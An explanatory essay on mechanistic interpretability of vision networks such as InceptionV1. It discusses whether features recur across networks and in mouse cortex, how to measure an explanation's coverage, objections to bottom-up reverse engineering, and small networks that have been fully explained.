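A catalogue of InceptionV1's features would be much more useful if other networks had the same features, because researchers would then need to study each one only once. Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that applies to every vision model.

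The obvious way to look for shared features is to run two networks on the same images and find pairs of units whose activations rise and fall together. Earlier researchers had found many highly correlated pairs this way. But units can be correlated without detecting the same thing. Suppose one network has a unit for fur and another has a unit for dogs. Of 100 photographs, 20 show dogs, two show fur coats and 78 show neither. If each unit has an activation of 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise, their correlation is

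$$\frac{20 \times 78 - 2 \times 0}{\sqrt{22 \times 78 \times 20 \times 80}} \approx 0.94$$

Only the responses to the two fur coats distinguish the units. A sceptic who thinks networks detect only texture could accept a correlation of 0.94 and still deny that either network has a dog detector.

Olah and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, in which researchers carefully characterize a feature in each network, then find related features over several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Two units that combine the same inputs in the same way are much more likely to be the same feature than two units that only respond similarly to a set of photographs.

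The evidence from Olah and colleagues, which they call anecdotal, falls well short of this standard. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. A couple of such low-level features also formed in networks trained on scenes, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch. But they show the matches as pictures and don't measure how similar the units are.

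*High-Low Frequency Detectors* covers only one family, but it also examines the weights. The table gives the layer where the team found the detectors, how far through the network that layer is, and whether the weights from the previous layer separate into one group for fine detail and one for coarse detail, as they do in InceptionV1.

| Network | Layer | Depth | Same two groups in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
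| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | Yes |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% | Yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | Yes |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | Not reported |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | Not reported | Yes |

The team matched individual detectors in three other networks, and in each one the detectors form a family that covers all orientations. They appear at similar depths even though the networks have very different numbers of layers. The two groups in the weights suggest that each network builds the detectors in the same way. This evidence comes closer to the stricter standard than anything else in the Circuits thread, though it covers one step between neighbouring layers rather than a circuit several layers long.

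Part of the similarity could come from the training data, since networks trained on the same photographs learn from the same blurred backgrounds. An AlexNet trained on scenes offers a partial check. The team found candidate detectors in three orientations in that network but doesn't report their weights.

Only some of the larger patterns carry over between networks. The split between colour and black and white appears in the first layers of many networks. Weight banding is also common, but it depends on the design of a network's final layers, and AlexNet lacks it. A unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 may therefore have no close counterpart in AlexNet, even if both networks recognize the same objects. The case for a shared catalogue is strongest for the early layers, where all the examples come from.

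### Looking for the same features in brains

Neuroscientists had found cells in animals that respond to curves before anyone studied curve detectors in networks. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that discovering a feature in a network first and then finding it in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality. They added that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

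Some cells in the macaque cortex respond selectively to blur. To learn what in natural scenes might explain this, Entezari and Bair (2019) showed AlexNet the simple shapes that experimenters had used with the monkeys. Many units were selective for blur, and a prominent group responded to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. These boundary units seem very similar to the high-low frequency detectors that the Circuits team described separately. Entezari and Bair suggested that such units could help separate objects from their backgrounds.

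The closest match in an animal so far comes from mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of cells in the primary visual cortex. They trained convolutional networks to predict each cell's response to any image. For each cell, they used the model to generate 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while each kept the predicted response to at least 85% of its maximum. This is much like feature visualization with a diversity term, except that the researchers could test the images on the real cell the next day. On average, the images produced 75% of the cell's response to its single best image.

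For many cells, the 20 images differed in only one part of the receptive field. That part responded to any piece of a certain texture, while the other part responded only to a particular pattern in a fixed position. The researchers call this bipartite invariance. In about three quarters of 1,200 randomly chosen cells, the texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern.

To test whether this helps detect boundaries, they replaced the bird and the background in photographs of birds with stripes of various widths and orientations. They ran the test on models of the cells, not on the mice. For 99.1% of the modelled cells, the best image contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in stripe width for 39.2% of cells, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Simulated versions of Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells mostly preferred uniform stripes.

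Ding and colleagues write that their cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors. They were not looking for such detectors, so they are less likely to have seen only what they expected. The real cells responded to the images that a convolutional network had found, and a different type of model produced similar images. Both results make it less likely that the network imposed its own features on the cells.

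But the match is not exact. In InceptionV1, the coarse side of a high-low frequency detector gets its input from units that respond to smooth or blurry regions. In the mouse, the fixed side depends on a specific pattern. Replacing that pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced the cells' response to 55%. A mouse cell and a unit in InceptionV1 could therefore both respond to the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background but respond differently to many other images, as the units for fur and for dogs do.

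A stricter test would compare how the cells and the units are built. Ding and colleagues had some data on this from a reconstruction of mouse cortex that maps the connections between cells whose responses are also known. In 706 connected pairs, involving 19 sending cells, the receiving cell tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the sending cell. The average increase on the researchers' index of variation was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting.

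That small difference is consistent with Hubel and Wiesel's idea that the brain builds tolerant cells from less tolerant ones, as conv2d1 does with Gabor filters. It does not show whether a bipartite cell receives fine detail from one group of cells and coarse detail from another, as the networks' detectors do. Finding out would require knowing many of the inputs to the same cell, which Ding and colleagues expect further work on the reconstruction to make possible.

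## Whether an account of the parts becomes an account of the network

The catalogue of InceptionV1's first five layers covers 1,056 units, about a tenth of the network if we accept Distill's total of around 10,000. This doesn't mean researchers can explain a tenth of what the network does. Describing units, explaining connections and building a working replacement for the network are different tasks, and work that does well on one can fail completely on another.

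### Three measures of coverage

Unit coverage is the share of units that someone has described. It is the easiest measure to calculate and to inflate, because a label that took two minutes counts as much as the months of work on unit 379. If we accept Olah's estimate that his team understood 3,000 units "quite well", unit coverage is 30%.

Weight coverage is the share of the total connection strength that an explanation accounts for, and it depends on how we add up the weights. Suppose a unit has five inputs with a weight of 1 and 95 inputs with a weight of 0.05, and we can explain only the five large ones. Those five make up 5% of the weights by number, 51% by total size and 95% by total squared size.

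Behaviour coverage is the share of the network's performance that remains when we run the explanation in its place:

$$\frac{P_{\text{explanation}} - P_{\text{guessing}}}{P_{\text{network}} - P_{\text{guessing}}}$$

If the network classifies 69% of photographs correctly, the explanation gets 35% right and guessing gets 0.1%, then behaviour coverage is about 51%. Even 100% coverage wouldn't show that the explanation gives the same answers as the network, because two classifiers that are each right 70% of the time can differ on 60% of the photographs. A stricter measure compares the explanation's answer with the network's on each photograph.

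Extreme cases show how far apart the measures can be:

| Explanation | Unit coverage | Weight coverage | Behaviour coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label for every unit, but no account of the weights | 100% | 0% | None, because labels alone can't classify an image |
| An exact copy of the network, with no labels or comments | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Everything except one unit through which all information passes | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 0% |

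The exact copy is a reason not to use behaviour coverage alone. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) therefore measures complexity as well as faithfulness, on the principle that a better explanation has a shorter total description.

Measuring behaviour coverage for a set of labels requires turning the labels into numbers. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, describes such a test in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. A person or program predicts each unit's activation from its description, the experimenter puts the predictions into the network in place of the real activations, and the drop in performance shows what the descriptions missed. A label such as "parted fur" would do badly on this test, since it doesn't specify whether an image should produce an activation of 5 or 500. Gao writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero"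 on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones.

Small losses can also compound across layers. Suppose, for illustration, that an explanation reproduces 90% of what each of InceptionV1's nine mixed layers does, and that the losses are independent and multiply. The whole explanation then reproduces $0.9^9$, or about 39%, of what the nine layers do together. To reproduce 90% overall, it would need to reproduce about 98.8% of what each layer does. Real losses may not multiply like this, because later layers may ignore some errors and amplify others.

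### The case for building up

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), this kind of work rests on the belief that a trained network has a mechanistic description that people can understand, and that careful reverse engineering can find it. Some computations have no such description. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that no useful patterns remain. But an image classifier learns from photographs in which wheels, eyes and edges recur, so it would be surprising if its weights reflected none of these patterns.

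The main argument for starting small is that claims about small circuits can be shown to be wrong. Olah and colleagues contrast this with benchmarks and user studies, which are common ways to judge interpretability research but often measure whether a method is useful rather than whether its claims are true. They prefer to study a network as biologists study an organism, and were willing to spend "thousands of hours" on its units and connections.

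Repetition reduces the work, by a factor of about fifty in Shah's estimate for the curve circuit. Olah and colleagues borrow the term "motif" from biology for a pattern that recurs in many circuits, such as equivariance or unioning over cases. Understanding a motif makes it easier to understand every circuit that contains it. Olah and colleagues think motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits, but they want a solid base of well-understood circuits first.

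The time needed to study every unit in a network depends greatly on how much detail is enough. The Circuits team expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors of mixed3b but spent months. The team says it understood the basics at first glance, from optimized images and photographs, and that this is usually possible for a family of units. Studying the 8,280 units of InceptionV1 for five minutes each would take 690 hours, or about four months of full-time work. If every ten units took three months, studying all of them would take 207 years.

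The faster estimate makes a complete catalogue look practical, but at a glance people mostly learn what activates a unit strongly. In the Tübingen experiments, people's predictions became much worse when the photographs were less extreme. A catalogue made this quickly could cover every unit and still fail Gao's replacement test.

### Objections and replies

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) grants that studies of hidden units give useful qualitative insights, but argues that even analysing every unit gives little quantitative or actionable insight into the mechanism of the whole network. Circuits partly answer this objection, since weights are quantities and a circuit yields numerical predictions. However, researchers have so far given this answer only for small pieces of InceptionV1.

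Another objection came from a reader of *Zoom In* soon after its publication, and concerns residual networks such as ResNet-50. In these networks, each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

The reader thought the success of very deep residual networks suggests a gradual "massaging" of the data, in which no one step combines curves into a circle. If so, the idea that networks build wholes from parts would describe InceptionV1 but not most of its successors.

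ResNetV2-50 builds its high-low frequency detectors from the same two groups of inputs as InceptionV1, so residual networks assemble at least some features from parts. These are early features, though, and later blocks could still refine features gradually instead of assembling them from parts. Circuits are also harder to trace in a residual network. A signal can go through each block or skip it, so 16 blocks give $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible routes.

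Another reader worried that researchers would become very good at telling stories about 95% of the weights while missing something important in the other 5%. One suggested response was to rebuild the network from the 95% and measure how much performance it loses. This is a good test because it measures how much of the network's behaviour the explained weights can reproduce. The hand-written curve circuit is the closest example, and its weakness with colours and textures suggests that the omitted weights mattered.

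Some people in the same discussion thought it unlikely that something as elaborate as a hidden goal would end up in the remainder by accident. They may be right, but a few hundred small weights there would still surprise users if they made a classifier mistake a spoon for a dog.

Published examples may also be unusually clear. The catalogue avoids this problem by including every unit in its five layers. In Borowski and colleagues' test, hand-picked units were only slightly easier than random ones. But the later layers have no comparable catalogue. Gao, who supports the bottom-up approach, also concedes that random units and connections in his team's language models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits they isolated.

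Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to the whole approach. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of weak, non-linear connections, and that scientists don't understand such systems by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules. The essay, published by AI Frontiers, makes three further arguments:

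- The weights of the largest current models fill terabytes. If a paragraph could explain such a model, it probably wouldn't have needed to be so large.
- A short explanation leaves out edge cases, and much of a network's complexity exists to handle them. Edge cases are also where many of the risks arise.
- Models often keep most of their behaviour when someone removes entire layers, so the organization of the parts must matter more than the parts themselves.

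They recommend starting with patterns of activity across many units that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthening or weakening those patterns directly.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers this kind of argument by pointing out that people designed and built neural networks, which are closed, deterministic systems. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. He accepts that current methods may not be good enough, but sees this as a reason to look for better ones.

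Potts is right about access, since anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can record every activation, whereas a meteorologist can't measure every molecule. But access doesn't make an explanation short. The argument about length is strong against anyone who hopes to explain a network in a paragraph, but weaker against the Circuits team, which expected to write thousands of entries. InceptionV1 is also small, with 6.8 million weights that take up about 27 megabytes. The argument about edge cases seems the hardest to answer, because the hand-written curve circuit lost this kind of detail.

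The argument from removing layers is less convincing, because redundancy between units would have the same effect, and explaining it requires looking at the units and their weights. Researchers can also work in both directions. For example, the Circuits team found weight banding, a property of a whole layer, while looking at individual weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends looking "down, around and up", a phrase from the philosophical literature on mechanistic explanation.

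### A comparison with the history of neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem decades earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes how the discovery of cells that respond to oriented bars or faces first suggested that single cells represent objects. Researchers then studied the information that many cells carry jointly, and later how activity changes over time and how other brain areas read it. The question of how the brain recognizes objects became several narrower questions, each requiring its own kind of evidence.

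In their view, research on convolutional networks has followed a remarkably similar path. It began with pictures of what units respond to, and the studies of selectivity and ablation came later. Hu and colleagues conclude that finding an interpretable unit doesn't amount to finding a mechanism, and they propose a set of principles for getting from one to the other:

| Principle | What researchers need to find out | Example |
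|---|---|---|
| P0 | How much the result depends on the way they measured it | Feature visualization can show structure only weakly tied to what the network computes |
| P1 | Whether they are studying the right object, such as a unit, a direction or a circuit | In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could read out task information even after excluding the selective cells |
| P2 | Whether the system uses the information it represents | Many visual areas carry information about an object's category, but only some of it predicts how people categorize |
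| P3 | What a component does, beyond the fact that changing it has an effect | Briefly silencing one region stops a zebra finch from singing properly, but a bird with permanent damage there recovers |
| P4 | How the components' roles depend on one another | Mice can restore planning activity in one half of the brain from the other half |
| P5 | What stays the same across conditions or networks, and whether this changes the answer to P1 | Separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different directions within the same larger space |

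The finch experiment is a reason to interpret ablations cautiously. If the region were necessary for song, permanent damage should have impaired song more than brief silencing did. Brief silencing apparently had such a large effect because it disturbed circuits downstream.

The mouse experiment shows how to investigate organization. Cells in both halves of a motor area are active before a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the end of the waiting period. Together, the two results show that the halves are coupled and partly redundant, which neither could have established alone. A similar experiment on the dog-head circuit would suppress the pathway for left-facing heads, then the one for right-facing heads, then both, and record what happens to the other units each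 time.

Hu and colleagues make an argument and interpret earlier work, but report no new experiments. Their principles would prevent many overstated claims about single units. However, the principles include no stopping point, because P5 leads back to P1. They also start from one behaviour of interest at a time, so someone could follow them all for "ski resort" and still know little about the other scene categories.

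### Narrowing the goal or keeping it

In 2025, some of the best-known researchers in the field gave up on complete reverse engineering as their goal. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said in an interview with Wiblin recorded in July that he no longer expected it to succeed. The interview's introduction describes a more modest aim of identifying "90% of the concepts it is using 90% of the time". This is also a coverage target, but it counts concepts, and no one has the complete list of concepts needed to calculate the percentage.

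Late that year, the team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It was disappointed by the progress that it and others had made on the ambitious goal. Its reasons include superposition, self-repair after ablations, and the persistent reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. The team now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and tests each idea on a concrete task. It still considers full reverse engineering "one bet among several", and thinks such work should also be judged by results on tasks.

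Some of the team's reasons apply only to recent language models, which can act over many steps and produce long chains of reasoning. InceptionV1 processes a photograph in a single pass. But superposition, redundancy and reconstruction error also occur in vision networks, so studying a simpler network removes only some of the difficulties.

Gao defends the ambitious goal. He compares mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from its output. He also expects that an approach is more likely to keep working on future systems if people know why it works. As evidence of progress, he notes that a 2022 circuit for a simple language task contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team can now explain tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. He acknowledges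 that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to have few connections, while the earlier circuit came from an ordinary model.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a network learns more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Gao might require only that a person can answer any particular question given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, the commenter argued, the person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could overturn it. This is a good objection to claims of certainty, but it has less force against claims of high but imperfect behaviour coverage, which researchers can measure without anyone having the whole explanation in mind.

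Other researchers still study whole networks but divide them differently. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for groups of weights that a network uses together, and requires the groups to add up to all of the network's weights. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists three more requirements: each part should be simple, each input should use as few parts as possible, and removing any combination of unused parts should leave the output unchanged.

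This method has been scaled to a language model with 28 million weights outside its word tables, about four times as many as InceptionV1 has. The parts sum to the original weights, so the division leaves nothing out, but it doesn't explain the weights until someone works out what each part does. *Targeted Recovery* also argues that decomposing only the parts that process a chosen set of inputs is useful and takes much less compute.

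*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that it has not converged on a single approach. The survey describes six research orientations, including the pragmatic and ambitious ones, which make different trade-offs between completeness, resources required and applicability.

### Small networks explained from end to end

A few vision networks, most of which classify handwritten digits, are simple enough to attempt a complete explanation. The simplest have no hidden units, only one weighted sum of 784 pixels for each of the ten digits. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) trained such a network with a different loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, and its 7,840 weights formed ten recognizable pictures of digits. Accuracy barely changed, at 92.49% compared with 92.50% for ordinary training, which produced weights that were much harder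 to read. A small convolutional network can exceed 99% on the same task.

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) calculated, for every unit in LeNet, how strongly its activation counts for or against each digit. The scores don't show how the units compute their activations, so they can't replace the network.

*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) describes a network for coloured digits in which each unit matched one known pattern. The network recognizes a blue "1" by detecting the colour blue and vertical strokes, then combining them. This is the kind of complete account the Circuits team hoped for, but the training method was designed to produce interpretable units, and coloured digits contain few patterns to find.

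Another approach replaces the ReLU with something easier to analyse. In a bilinear layer, each unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. Any output of the layer is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which we can rewrite exactly as

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Here $Q$ is a table calculated from the weights. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are patterns to compare with the image, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ determine how strongly each match counts for or against the output. For example, a unit that multiplies two pixels computes

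$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

With $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, both sides equal 6. The unit has one pattern for what the pixels share, which raises its output, and one for their difference, which lowers it.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) applied this to handwritten digits. The most important patterns for each digit resembled the digit or one of its curved strokes. In networks trained without measures against overfitting, some patterns focused on stray pixels near the edge, so this flaw could be found from the weights without test images. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that the network still performs well after the patterns with small eigenvalues are dropped.

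This method comes closer than the other examples to high coverage on all three measures. The full set of patterns reproduces the layer exactly, and a smaller set reproduces most of its performance. People can describe many of the top patterns, though not necessarily the rest. But the method works only for networks with bilinear layers, so it can't explain InceptionV1 as it is.

*Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging* (2026) reverses the procedure by starting with the explanation. Its network has a single convolutional layer of ten 3×3 filters, followed by a ReLU, averaging over blocks of 16 pixels, and a weighted sum that produces the answer. With two output categories, the network has 1,082 weights and biases, 100 for the filters and 982 for the output. A language model can write them all from rules that a radiologist might use, because there are few of them and each weight belongs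 to a particular filter, image region or category. The designers chose a single layer because deeper networks combine features of features, and their weights no longer correspond to such rules.
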